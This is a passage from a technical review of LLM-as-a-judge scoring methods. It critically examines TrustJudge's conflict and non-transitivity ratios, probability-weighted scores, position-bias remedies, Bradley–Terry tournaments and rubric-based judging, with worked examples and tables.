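The *conflict ratio* (CR) is the share of answer pairs whose single scores contradict the judge's own pairwise comparison. Let S_x and S_y be the scores of answers x and y. Let C be 1 if x wins the comparison, −1 if y wins and 0 if they tie. A pair counts as a conflict in any of these cases:

- S_x > S_y, but C is 0 or −1
- S_x < S_y, but C is 0 or 1
- S_x = S_y, but C is 1 or −1

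Measuring CR requires no labels. CR captures a weakness that *FairJudge* also lists among the basic limitations of LLM judges but addresses through training.

The third case complicates comparisons between scales. A judge that prints scores from 1 to 5 gives many answers equal scores, and each tie counts as a conflict unless the pairwise comparison is also a tie. A finer score breaks most of these ties, so it can lower CR without containing more information about quality.

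For example, suppose 30 of 100 pairs have equal scores. In the pairwise comparisons, the judge picks a winner in 24 of those 30 and declares a tie in the other 6, so 24 pairs conflict. If a coin flip breaks every tied score, about 12 of the 24 will agree with the comparison by luck, while the 6 tied comparisons become conflicts. Conflicts fall from 24 to about 18, which lowers CR by about six percentage points.

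Breaking score ties at random lowers CR whenever fewer than a third of the equal-score pairs are also ties in the pairwise comparison. A finer score should therefore beat both the printed integer and random tie-breaking before anyone credits it with extra information.

### The information-loss theorem

Wang and colleagues support using the mean with a short theorem. They take two answers and two possible scores, s_m and s_a. For the first answer, the judge assigns probability 1 − ε₁ to s_m and ε₁ to s_a. For the second, the probabilities are 1 − ε₂ and ε₂. ε₁ and ε₂ are different numbers between 0 and 0.5.

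Since s_m is more probable in both cases, greedy decoding prints s_m for both answers. The means, however, differ by:

(ε₁ − ε₂)(s_a − s_m)

Neither factor is zero, so the two answers always have different means. For example, when the scores are 3 and 4, ε₁ = 0.378 and ε₂ = 0.1 give means of 3.38 and 3.10.

So greedy decoding can lose distinctions that the mean keeps, but the reverse can also happen. Suppose a judge is certain that one answer deserves a 3. For another answer, it assigns probabilities of 0.6 to a 4, 0.2 to a 2 and 0.2 to a 1. Greedy decoding gives the answers a 3 and a 4, while both means are 3. The mean therefore doesn't preserve "the full entropy" of the judge's assessment, as Wang and colleagues write. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the mean as its standard score but separately measures how far the whole distribution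 is from a reference distribution.

The theorem also doesn't show that the extra distinctions reflect differences in quality. If a judge prefers long answers, its probabilities probably contain that preference too, and the mean would record it more precisely.

Entropy, which Wang and colleagues use to measure information, has a similar weakness. It is highest when all outcomes are equally likely (the formula is −Σ p log p), so a judge that scored at random would have very high entropy. Wang and colleagues report that softmax, their normalisation step, raised the average entropy of five-point scores from 0.57 to 1.57 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.49 to 1.63 for Llama-3.1-70B. They calculated these figures over six rounds of scoring. If the figures describe how much the scores varied between rounds, part of the rise is only because repeated runs gave slightly different decimals.

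### How much TrustJudge lowered CR

The main test used 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The table shows CR for each scoring method. The middle columns come from an ablation, which tests parts of a method separately.

| Judge | Printed score, 1–5 | Softmax, 1–5 | 100-point scale | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
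| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | – | – | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 26.10% | 24.54% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 17.08% | 17.94% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.35% | 24.03% | 22.10% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 25.50% | 24.01% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

TrustJudge had the lowest CR for all four judges on which Wang and colleagues compared the three methods, but G-Eval alone achieved most of the improvement. For Llama-3.1-70B, TrustJudge lowered CR by 8.43 percentage points and G-Eval lowered it by 7.55. Wang and colleagues describe TrustJudge's advantage over G-Eval as about 1 to 2 points, but in their table it ranges from 0.35 to 1.56 and is below 1 for three of the four judges. The smallest differences could easily be noise, especially since many of the pairs share a question.

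Neither column in the ablation matches the full method, so the ablation appears to test each change on its own. If so, the 100-point column shows the effect of asking for a score out of 100 without using probabilities. That change helped more than softmax did for every judge except Llama-3.1-70B. This would be good news for teams whose judge doesn't return probabilities, but it is also the result for which the effect of broken ties on CR is hardest to rule out.

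The baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. Wang and colleagues list a temperature of 1 for their judging runs. At that temperature, the judge in the Hawaii example would print a 4 in 38% of draws. Some of the conflicts with printed scores may come from this random sampling, and greedy decoding would avoid those conflicts without taking the mean.

Finer scales do not necessarily make a judge more accurate. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) cites a paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues which, according to its title, found that agreement with humans is highest on a scale from 0 to 5. TrustJudge's accuracy results are modest. Its 100-point version was closer to the reference score than the printed integer was on 52% to 55.6% of items, depending on the judge. For the five-point version, the range was 45% to 57%. This measure slightly disadvantages the mean, because an integer that exactly matches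 the reference can't lose, but the results don't suggest an improvement as large as the drop in CR.

### Where G-Eval did better

Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on eight types of task, using 1,200 answers to 120 questions. The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. These are their average conflict ratios:

| Task | Printed score | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
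| Coding | 25.3% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Reasoning | 23.0% | 21.2% | 20.7% |
| Writing | 26.2% | 24.1% | 23.9% |
| Maths | 19.4% | 20.1% | 19.6% |
| STEM | 21.5% | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Humanities | 21.1% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Roleplay | 26.5% | 20.5% | 23.4% |
| Extraction | 23.6% | 21.5% | 22.8% |

G-Eval had the lowest CR in STEM, humanities, roleplay and extraction, and the printed score had the lowest in maths. G-Eval averaged 20.1% across all eight tasks, slightly better than TrustJudge's 20.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that TrustJudge suits open-ended tasks, while G-Eval suits factual ones. Roleplay doesn't fit this explanation, because it is among the most open-ended tasks and G-Eval had its largest lead there.

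The averages also hide cases where both methods made things worse. When Qwen2.5-7B judged writing, CR rose from 21% with printed scores to 30% with either method.

Some of these results are probably based on very few pairs. Gemma's conflict ratios in humanities were 12.24%, 2.04% and 6.12%, which match 6, 1 and 3 conflicts out of 49. If the sample was 49 pairs, a single pair changes the ratio by two percentage points, and most of the gaps between G-Eval and TrustJudge are too small to interpret.

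### An error in the printed formula

TrustJudge's equation for a single score doesn't match the four steps above. As printed in the September 2025 version, it is:

S = [Σ s′ × exp(P(s′)) / Σ exp(P(s′))] × (s_max − s_min) / (s′_max − s′_min)

Here s′ is a score on the finer scale and P(s′) is its probability. The part in brackets is an average weighted by softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total of the results. Softmax is appropriate for logarithms of probabilities, because exponentiating them recovers the probabilities. *ReGround* (2026), which uses a model to judge whether passages are relevant to reviewers' comments, applies softmax to logarithms in this way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probabilities themselves and divides each by their total.

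The TrustJudge equation exponentiates the probabilities. A certain score then has a weight of exp(1), or 2.72, while an impossible score has a weight of exp(0), or 1. On a 100-point scale, the impossible scores overwhelm the rest:

| Judge's probabilities | Ordinary mean | Printed formula, before conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 1 | 1 | 49.7 |
| Certain of 90 | 90 | 51.2 |
| Half on 90, half on 100 | 95 | 51.1 |
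| Certain of 100 | 100 | 51.3 |

All possible results fall between 49.7 and 51.3. The narrow range would be harmless if the order were right, but the second and third rows are reversed. An answer equally likely to get 90 or 100 scores below one certain to get 90. This happens because the formula gives more total weight to a single certain score than to two scores that share the probability. On the five-point scale, the formula would give the Hawaii post 3.07 instead of 3.38.

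The conversion back to the original scale also has an error. It multiplies by 4/99 but never subtracts the old minimum or adds the new one, so a score of 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5, and a score of 1 becomes 0.04 instead of 1. Every score comes out 0.96 points too low, which can't affect CR but would matter in a comparison with human scores.

Several details suggest that the equation is a misprint. The text describes converting the probabilities into logits, the usual input to softmax, and the theorem uses the ordinary mean. The paper has other slips, such as a baseline for Llama-3.1-8B of 39.73% in one passage and 29.73% in the tables. The accuracy results also make little sense under the published formula. With both errors, every answer scored on the 100-point scale would fall between 2.0 and 2.1 out of 5. The reference scores were spread evenly across the rating levels, so a nearly constant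 score could hardly have beaten the printed integers more than half the time.

Other results suggest the opposite. When nearly all the probability is on valid scores, the normalised mean and G-Eval's sum are almost identical. Yet on the five-point scale, softmax had a higher CR than G-Eval, by 0.8 to 2.3 points, for all three judges that had results for both methods. The five-point version of TrustJudge was also closer to the reference score than G-Eval on 60% to 65% of items. Either the softmax step did more than normalise, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

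The front page of Wang and colleagues' code repository describes the score only as an expectation over rating probabilities, so it remains unclear which calculation produced the published results. A team that wants to use the idea should take the mean rating, weighted by the normalised probabilities. The G-Eval results are better evidence for this method because they don't depend on the disputed formula.

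### Using the scores for training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether TrustJudge's scores make better training data. They started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B already trained on example answers. Various LLMs answered 5,000 questions, and the judge's scores determined which answers to prefer. The researchers then trained the Llama and Qwen models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed reference model.

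| Model | Win rate before DPO | After DPO with 5-point scores | After DPO with TrustJudge | Gain over 5-point scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.95% | 20.93% | 24.16% | 3.23 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.07% | 15.09% | 18.76% | 3.67 points |

The gains of 16.21 points for Llama and 10.69 for Qwen are relative to the models before DPO, although the paper describes them as gains "over 5-point baselines". Most of that improvement also occurred with five-point scores.

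Correcting the win rate for verbosity bias shrinks the real gains further, to 1.39 points for Llama and 1.72 for Qwen. With 805 questions, each uncorrected win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, so these results are encouraging at best. They fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that models trained with finer ratings usually did slightly better. But the TrustJudge test both changed the scale and added softmax, and it had no G-Eval condition, so we can't tell from it which change helped.

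### Finding the right probabilities

Reading the probabilities is harder than reading a printed score. A judge's explanation may contain other numbers, such as "Step 2" or "5 charts", and software that reads the probabilities at the wrong token will compute a meaningless average. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate both images and text, describes one solution. The software first looks for a digit after "Score:", then for a digit soon after the word "score" or "rating". If it finds neither, it uses the last valid digit in the output. The researchers checked 300 outputs by hand and found no errors.

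The same verdict can also correspond to several tokens, for example a letter with or without a space before it. *Auditing the Judge* deals with this by adding up all the tokens for "yes" and all the tokens for "no", then calculating:

P(yes) = total for "yes" / (total for "yes" + total for "no")

The paper uses this probability as its baseline because a printed yes or no creates many ties and loses most of the information needed for ranking.

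Commercial interfaces often return only the 20 most probable tokens, which is usually enough for a five-point scale. When a score was missing from Gemini 2.5 Flash's top 20, *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* assigned it a probability of 0.00001, which has almost no effect on a mean. On a 100-point scale, at least 80 scores will be missing, but this does little harm if their combined probability is small. Some models pose a bigger problem because they write numbers one digit at a time, so the probabilities at the first digit can separate the seventies from the eighties but not 81 from 89.

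### How far to trust the probabilities

The verdict probabilities may be a poor estimate of the chance that a verdict is correct, even when a team reads them properly. Landesberg tested this on 490 pairs of answers, with discouraging results. He obtained the probability that A was better both by asking the judge for an estimate and by reading the token probabilities. He then grouped the pairs by probability and checked how often A won.

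| Probability range | Mean estimate when asked | A won | Mean token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

When the token probabilities put A's chances at 98% on average, A won only 61% of the time. The average error over the five groups was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for the judge's own estimates. Landesberg thinks token probabilities do worse because they reflect the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer. He recommends asking the judge for an estimate when a system needs to decide which verdicts to trust.

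This is weaker evidence against using the mean to rank answers. A judge can be overconfident about every answer and still rank them correctly, as long as better answers get higher means. But A's win rate in Landesberg's test didn't rise steadily with the token probability, which suggests that the ranking can be wrong too. However, the average gives each group equal weight, and the middle groups may contain few pairs.

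In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues found a related problem in pairwise comparisons. The judges' probabilities were inconsistent across pairs, which limited how well the researchers could rank answers directly from them.

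## The case for combining both orders of a comparison

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and count an answer as the winner only if it wins both times. If the verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) credits this rule to Zheng and colleagues and notes that researchers also use it widely to collect comparisons for training.

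The rule stops an answer from winning because of its position, but it can produce many ties. In an early test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) applied the rule to Claude Sonnet 4 and got ties on 33% of pairs, although that judge had shown almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical.

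If a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree and the result is recorded as a tie, the tie often means only that the order changed the verdict, not that the answers are about equally good. This rule also discards how strongly the judge preferred one answer in each order. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), one of the first papers on position bias, keeps some of that information by having the judge score both answers in both orders and averaging each answer's scores.

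*The Format is the Filter* (2026) sets out the algebra. Suppose a verdict runs from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let q be the judge's preference for answer X over answer Y, and let b be the pull of the first position. When X comes first, the verdict is v₁ = q + b. When Y comes first, it is v₂ = −q + b. Therefore:

q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2 and b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

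If the judge rates the first answer much better (+2) when X comes first and slightly better (+1) when Y does, then q is 0.5 and b is 1.5. The usual rule treats this as a tie, but the positive q indicates a slight preference for X.

The estimate is less reliable near the ends of the scale. If q and b were both 1.5, v₁ should be 3, but the judge can't score above 2, so q and b are both estimated as 1. If the judge can only name a winner, the estimate of q is 0 whenever the two orders disagree. We then need the judge's verdict probabilities to tell which answer it leans toward.

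### How ties become contradictions

The usual rule can create contradictions even when the judge's underlying preferences are consistent. Suppose a judge rates answers A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1 for quality, and adds 1.5 to whichever answer comes first. A and B are one point apart, which is less than the bonus, so whichever comes first wins and the pair counts as a tie. The same is true of B and C. A and C are two points apart, so A wins in both orders. So A ties B and B ties C, but A beats C.

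How much the contradiction matters depends on how the verdicts are used. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), which tests judges at choosing among sampled answers, gives an answer one point for winning in both orders and gives each answer half a point when the orders disagree. In the example, A gets 1.5 points, B gets 1 and C gets 0.5, which is the correct ranking. The contradiction causes harm if someone takes the ties literally and concludes that B is as good as A.

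In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues count such contradictions with the *non-transitivity ratio* (NTR), the share of answer sets of a given size that contain at least one transitivity violation. They define two types:

- Circular inconsistency: x beats y and y beats z, but x doesn't beat z.
- Inequality inconsistency: x ties y and y ties z, but x doesn't tie z.

The first type is broader than its name suggests, because it includes cases where x and z tie. Three answers make three pairs with three possible verdicts each, so there are 27 combinations:

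| Pattern | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent ranking, possibly with ties | 13 | A beats B, B beats C, A beats C |
| True cycle | 2 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Two wins in a row, then a tie | 6 | A beats B, B beats C, A ties C |
| Two ties and a win | 6 | A ties B, B ties C, A beats C |

Twelve of the 14 ways that three pairwise verdicts can violate transitivity involve a tie. A judge that chose at random between A, B and a tie would violate transitivity in 52% of triples, compared with 25% if it chose only between A and B. Banning ties can therefore roughly halve a judge's measured inconsistency even if its verdicts are random.

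NTR also grows with the size of the set. Five answers contain ten triples, and one inconsistent triple is enough for the whole set to count as inconsistent. If inconsistencies were independent, an NTR of 15% for sets of five would mean that only about 1.6% of triples were inconsistent.

### The effect on model rankings

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, ranks chatbots by how often they beat one fixed opponent. This makes sense only if the choice of opponent doesn't affect the ranking. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4 Turbo compared 20 models with one another, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They then used each model in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout, and on average, any two rankings put 61% of the models in the same position.

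Models with different strengths can produce a loop in the totals even if the judge never contradicts itself on any one question. Suppose a judge ranks three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C on one question, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B on two of the three questions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

Xu and colleagues also measured contradictions on single questions. They treated an averaged probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, then repeated the count without this band. The table shows the share of questions with a violation across four groups of three models:

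| Judge | With the tie band | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 0.2–2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 0.2–2.0% |

Most of the violations therefore depended on calling close results ties. (Two of the 14 patterns in the paper's printed list of violations are actually consistent rankings. This looks like a misprint, since counting them would have produced much higher figures without the band.)

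GPT-3.5 Turbo's low figures in the last column do not mean it is a good judge. Position bias affected its verdicts on over 96% of questions. Xu and colleagues suspect that once they averaged out this bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the results and kept them consistent.

A judge's preferences can become more consistent across answer orders while becoming less transitive. On the three most closely matched models, asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain itself before choosing raised the number of questions on which all three preferences stayed the same when the order was swapped from 217 to 301. It also raised the number of questions with a transitivity violation from 68 to 153.

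### A tournament instead of a fixed opponent

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. They turn the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The fitted strengths are those that make the observed results most probable. They always form a ranking, so the method averages over the judge's contradictions rather than removing them, and no single opponent has much influence.

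The tournament ranking was closer than AlpacaEval's to the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. After a correction for answer length, the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. Of the 190 pairs among the 20 models, the number in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13. The length correction helped more, reducing the number of wrong pairs in AlpacaEval's ranking from 35 to 17.

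A full tournament requires many matches, so Xu and colleagues also propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which needs fewer. SWIM first pairs a new model with a random opponent. After each match, it updates the model's estimated strength and picks the remaining opponent closest in strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes five matches instead of 20, and ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 instead of 190. SWIM matched human rankings almost as well as the full tournament.

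The Bradley–Terry model can also handle position bias. *DIAL* (2026) cites work from the 1970s that adds a term for order, so that the strength difference between the first answer and the second becomes β₁ − β₂ + γ, where γ is the advantage of coming first. Comparisons in both orders are enough to estimate γ without human labels, though *DIAL* also uses some human comparisons. Researchers have to fit γ separately for each judge. In *BayesJudge*, the estimated position effect is −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (negative values favour the second answer).

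### Adding the probabilities

TrustJudge tackles the problem earlier, when it combines the two verdicts on a single pair. Its main method, likelihood-aware aggregation, adds up the probability of each outcome over both orders and picks the largest total. It needs no more calls than the usual rule, but it does need the judge's probabilities. For example:

| | X wins | Y wins | Tie | Most probable verdict |
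|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order one (X first) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | X |
| Order two (Y first) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Y |
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.25 | Y |

The usual rule declares a tie because the first answer won both times. The sum favors Y because Y won by 0.30 when it came first, while X won by only 0.15 when it did.

If appearing first adds the same amount to an answer's lead in both orders, combining the orders cancels the bias exactly. If the amount depends on the answers, for example because the judge favours the first answer only when it is long, some bias remains.

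When both orders give the same verdict, the sum gives it too, because an outcome that is most probable in each order also has the largest total. So if the usual rule also takes the most probable verdict in each order, the method differs from it only when the orders disagree.

Wang and colleagues prove that the combined verdict is symmetric, meaning that swapping the answers can't change the winner. Let k be 1 if the first-named answer wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie. The total for outcome k is:

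m(k; X, Y) = p(k | X, Y) + p(−k | Y, X)

Now name the answers in the opposite order. A win for X, which was outcome 1, becomes outcome −1, and its total is:

m(−1; Y, X) = p(−1 | Y, X) + p(1 | X, Y) = m(1; X, Y)

These are the same two numbers added in a different order. The same holds for a win for Y and for a tie, so the same outcome always has the largest total.

This is an advantage over asking the judge once, but not over the usual rule, which is also symmetric because two verdicts that disagree still disagree whichever is listed first. Symmetry also holds only for a given set of probabilities, so the winner can still change if the judge writes a new explanation.

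Symmetry doesn't rule out cycles either. Suppose the totals are 1.1 to 0.7 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, with 0.2 for a tie each time. All three verdicts are symmetric, yet they form a cycle. This can happen because the method treats each pair separately, without checking that the verdicts are consistent with each other. A team that needs a ranking still needs something like the Bradley–Terry model.

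### Choosing by perplexity

TrustJudge's second method uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it, perplexity is:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

If the tokens in a three-token text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the text's perplexity is 4, as though the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable.

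The paper describes in three different ways which text to measure:

- The introduction refers to the responses themselves and prefers the one with lower perplexity.
- The algorithm measures X followed by Y, then Y followed by X, and adopts the verdict from the order with lower perplexity.
- The theoretical section measures the explanation (the "rationale") that goes with each possible verdict.

These are different methods. The first favors predictable writing and could leave the judge's verdict out entirely. The second is a way to choose which of two verdicts to trust, but it is unclear why the more predictable order should give the better one. The third is the easiest to defend, since a judge might write a more predictable explanation for a verdict that fits the evidence. It may also be what the researchers did with the GPT models, because OpenAI's chat interface returns probabilities for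 the text a model writes but not for the prompt. Anyone who wants to use the method should check the code first.

Wang and colleagues support it with an argument about entropy. They turn the perplexities of the three explanations into a confidence for each outcome k:

p(k) ∝ exp(−γ × PPL(k))

Here γ is any positive constant, unrelated to the position term above. If the three perplexities are not all equal, the confidences also differ, so their entropy is below the maximum. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method bases its decision on a "more certain (lower-entropy) signal".

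The mathematics is correct, but it is not evidence that the verdict is right. Suppose the three perplexities are 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. The first outcome gets a confidence of 37% with γ = 1 and 99% with γ = 50, although the evidence is the same. A rule that always chose the answer whose first word came earlier in the alphabet would have zero entropy, regardless of which answer was better. The argument also seems inconsistent with the paper's case for mean scores, in which higher entropy is an advantage.

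### TrustJudge's results

Wang and colleagues compared the usual rule with summed probabilities on answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Besides NTR, they report *exact match*, the share of pairs on which the verdict matches the reference verdict. If the reference has a winner, a tie counts as wrong. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Judge | NTR, sets of five: usual rule | NTR: summed | Exact match: usual rule | Exact match: summed | Ties a coin flip would need to match the gain |
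|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.69% | 17.76% | 72.06% | 78.91% | 13.7% of pairs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.03% | 8.46% | 75.67% | 81.68% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.22% | 4.40% | 80.42% | 81.61% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.33% | 6.01% | 78.67% | 81.51% | 5.7% |

NTR drops sharply for every judge. On sets of four, the perplexity method also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's NTR from 20.3% to 6.6%, though summed probabilities lowered it further, to 3.8%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the perplexity method did better, with an NTR of 4.8% compared with 6.3% for summed probabilities. Neither method was better on every task. When judging writing, Llama-3.1-8B had an NTR of 15% with the perplexity method and 2% with summed probabilities, while Qwen2.5-7B had 5% and 11%.

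NTR depends heavily on the test. Under the usual rule, Llama-3.1-70B's average NTR for sets of four was 7% in the main test, but 45% when it judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately on a different set of answers. Summing the probabilities lowered the 45% to 16%.

### Would a coin flip do as well?

Both of TrustJudge's methods turn many ties into wins, and that alone would improve both measures. To show that the probabilities help, researchers would need to compare them with breaking each tie by a coin flip. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

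Exact match counts a tie as wrong whenever a pair has a correct winner, so replacing those ties with coin flips would get about half of them right. Exact match rose by 1.19 percentage points for Llama-3.1-70B, and coin flips would produce the same gain if the usual rule had declared ties on 2.4% of pairs, assuming those pairs all had a winner. The usual rule could easily have produced that many ties, since even the most stable judge in SAGE changed its verdict on 7% of the easy pairs. For the two smaller Llama models, coin flips would match the gain only if ties made up about half of the usual rule's errors, which is possible but less certain.

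Settling disagreements with a coin flip also has the same expected accuracy as asking the judge once in a random order. When the two orders give different winners, exactly one is right, so an order picked at random gives the right winner half the time. On pairs with a correct winner, the usual rule therefore does worse than asking once, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

Soumik's results fit this. On LLMBar, where every pair has a correct winner, the usual rule of scoring disagreements as ties lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points compared with a single call. On MT-Bench, where human graders sometimes choose a tie, it raised agreement by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Soumik recommends against swapping on tests like LLMBar, but the results are instead an argument against scoring disagreements as ties there.

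Breaking ties with a coin flip would probably lower NTR too. If A ties B, B ties C, and A beats C, only one of the four ways the two coins can land produces a cycle, so coin flips remove 75% of these violations. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties C, a coin flip removes half. But three answers that all tie are consistent, and coin flips turn them into a cycle a quarter of the time.

Wang and colleagues say that most of the inconsistencies they found came from ties. Summing probabilities lowered NTR for sets of five by 68% to 77%, which is close to the best that breaking ties by coin flip could do on single triples. Coin flips might not have matched this on sets of five, because all-tied triples and sets with several violations would make them less effective. But without testing them, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the judge's probabilities and how much from having fewer ties.

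The earlier paper by Wang, Zhang and Choi comes closest to a coin-flip control, because it gave half a point for a tie, which is what a coin flip would earn on average. It tested whether to combine the verdicts from the two orders or to combine the probabilities and then choose a verdict. For Llama-3.1-8B, with ties allowed and an explanation before each verdict, combining probabilities instead of verdicts raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. So when this judge's verdicts depended on the order, its probabilities still contained a lot of information about which answer was better.

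The gains were smaller when the judge had to name a winner, at 5.3 points on RewardBench and 3.8 on MT-Bench. For GPT-4o, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.0 points, depending on the benchmark and on whether it wrote an explanation before its verdict. A stronger judge has fewer order-dependent verdicts to correct. The paper didn't measure transitivity, so the question about NTR remains unanswered.

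### When to keep a tie

Forcing a winner is a drawback when a system needs to know how sure the judge is. In the same Llama-3.1-8B test, combining the probabilities first and naming the most probable outcome raised the mean squared error, which penalizes a confident mistake more than a tie, from 0.240 to 0.265 on RewardBench and from 0.192 to 0.222 on MT-Bench. Using the average preference as a number, instead of naming a winner, gave lower errors than either procedure, at 0.222 on RewardBench and 0.155 on MT-Bench, with almost the same accuracy.

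TrustJudge lets users bring ties back with a tolerance, δ. For summed probabilities, the method declares a tie if the two largest totals differ by at most δ. In the example above, the difference is 0.15, so a tolerance of 0.1 would leave Y as the winner and 0.2 would produce a tie. For the perplexity method, δ applies to the difference in perplexity between the two orders. The default is 0, but Wang and colleagues recommend a small positive value.

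A larger tolerance also brings back the contradictions, as Xu and colleagues' tie band did. The right setting therefore depends on the use. Best-of-N selection has to pick one response, so a tolerance of 0 makes sense there. A team that sends close comparisons to a person would want a larger one, and should keep the totals as well as the verdicts.

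## The case for fixed rubrics and controlled presentation

Combining both orders corrects a verdict after the judge has given it. Supporters of fixed rubrics want to keep verdicts from shifting in the first place. They think a judge without clear criteria forms new standards for each pair, based partly on the answers it is comparing.

Feng and colleagues call this *situational preference*. Suppose a judge compares three explanations of the tides. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for examples. Each verdict is defensible, but together they form a loop. A judge that always put accuracy first would avoid the loop.

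### One rubric for every pair

To test this idea, Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric for each question in SAGE's hard set and apply it to all 15 pairs of answers to that question. IPI, which measures how unstable verdicts are when the two answers swap order, fell by 16.1%. TOV, the number of verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking, fell by 11.0%.

They also ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. The rubric percentages work out if this model's low-effort result is the baseline, so it was apparently the judge in both tests. The last column below is what remains of TOV after subtracting 15 × IPI, the amount that order instability guarantees.

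| Setting | IPI | TOV | TOV − 15 × IPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.427 | 6.726 | 0.32 |
| Medium effort | 0.413 | 6.505 | 0.31 |
| High effort | 0.416 | 6.590 | 0.35 |
| One rubric per question | 0.358 | 5.988 | 0.62 |

Medium reasoning effort lowered IPI by only 3%, and high effort did no better than medium. This makes it less likely that the rubric worked only by letting the judge reason more. When the researchers told 13 judges to give a verdict without an explanation, IPI on the hard set rose for seven (from 0.413 to 0.649 for Qwen3-30B) and fell for six (from 0.467 to 0.349 for DeepSeek-V3).

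It is less clear that the rubric helped by reducing situational preference. Criteria that depend only on the pair would stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so shifting criteria should mainly cause loops across pairs. Yet the whole improvement was in order stability, and the last column nearly doubled. The rubric didn't necessarily create loops, because unstable pairs can hide them and there were now fewer unstable pairs. But the theory doesn't predict this pattern unless the judge's criteria also depend on which answer it reads first.

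A more direct test would have the judge write a new rubric for each pair. If IPI fell just as much, the benefit would come from having a rubric, not from keeping it fixed. The published results include neither this comparison nor the accuracy of the verdicts that used a rubric.

The criteria may also need to fit the question. Feng and colleagues tried other prompts on Qwen3-4B, including one with a short list of general criteria such as accuracy and clarity, and reported little change in consistency. One criterion in that prompt, as printed, is whether the answer is "hard to understand", which is presumably a mistake, and a consistency test can't detect mistakes of this kind.

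### Nine strategies, five judges

In a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Soumik compared nine strategies, counting a plain prompt as one. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all now well behind the best models. They compared 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar and 375 that Soumik built to measure biases. The paper describes six strategies in detail:

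| Strategy | What the judge does | Calls per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives a verdict with reasons, from a minimal prompt | 1 |
| Rubric | Also scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Step by step | Analyses the answers in steps before the verdict | 1 |
| Swap | Judges both orders, with a tie if they disagree | 2 |
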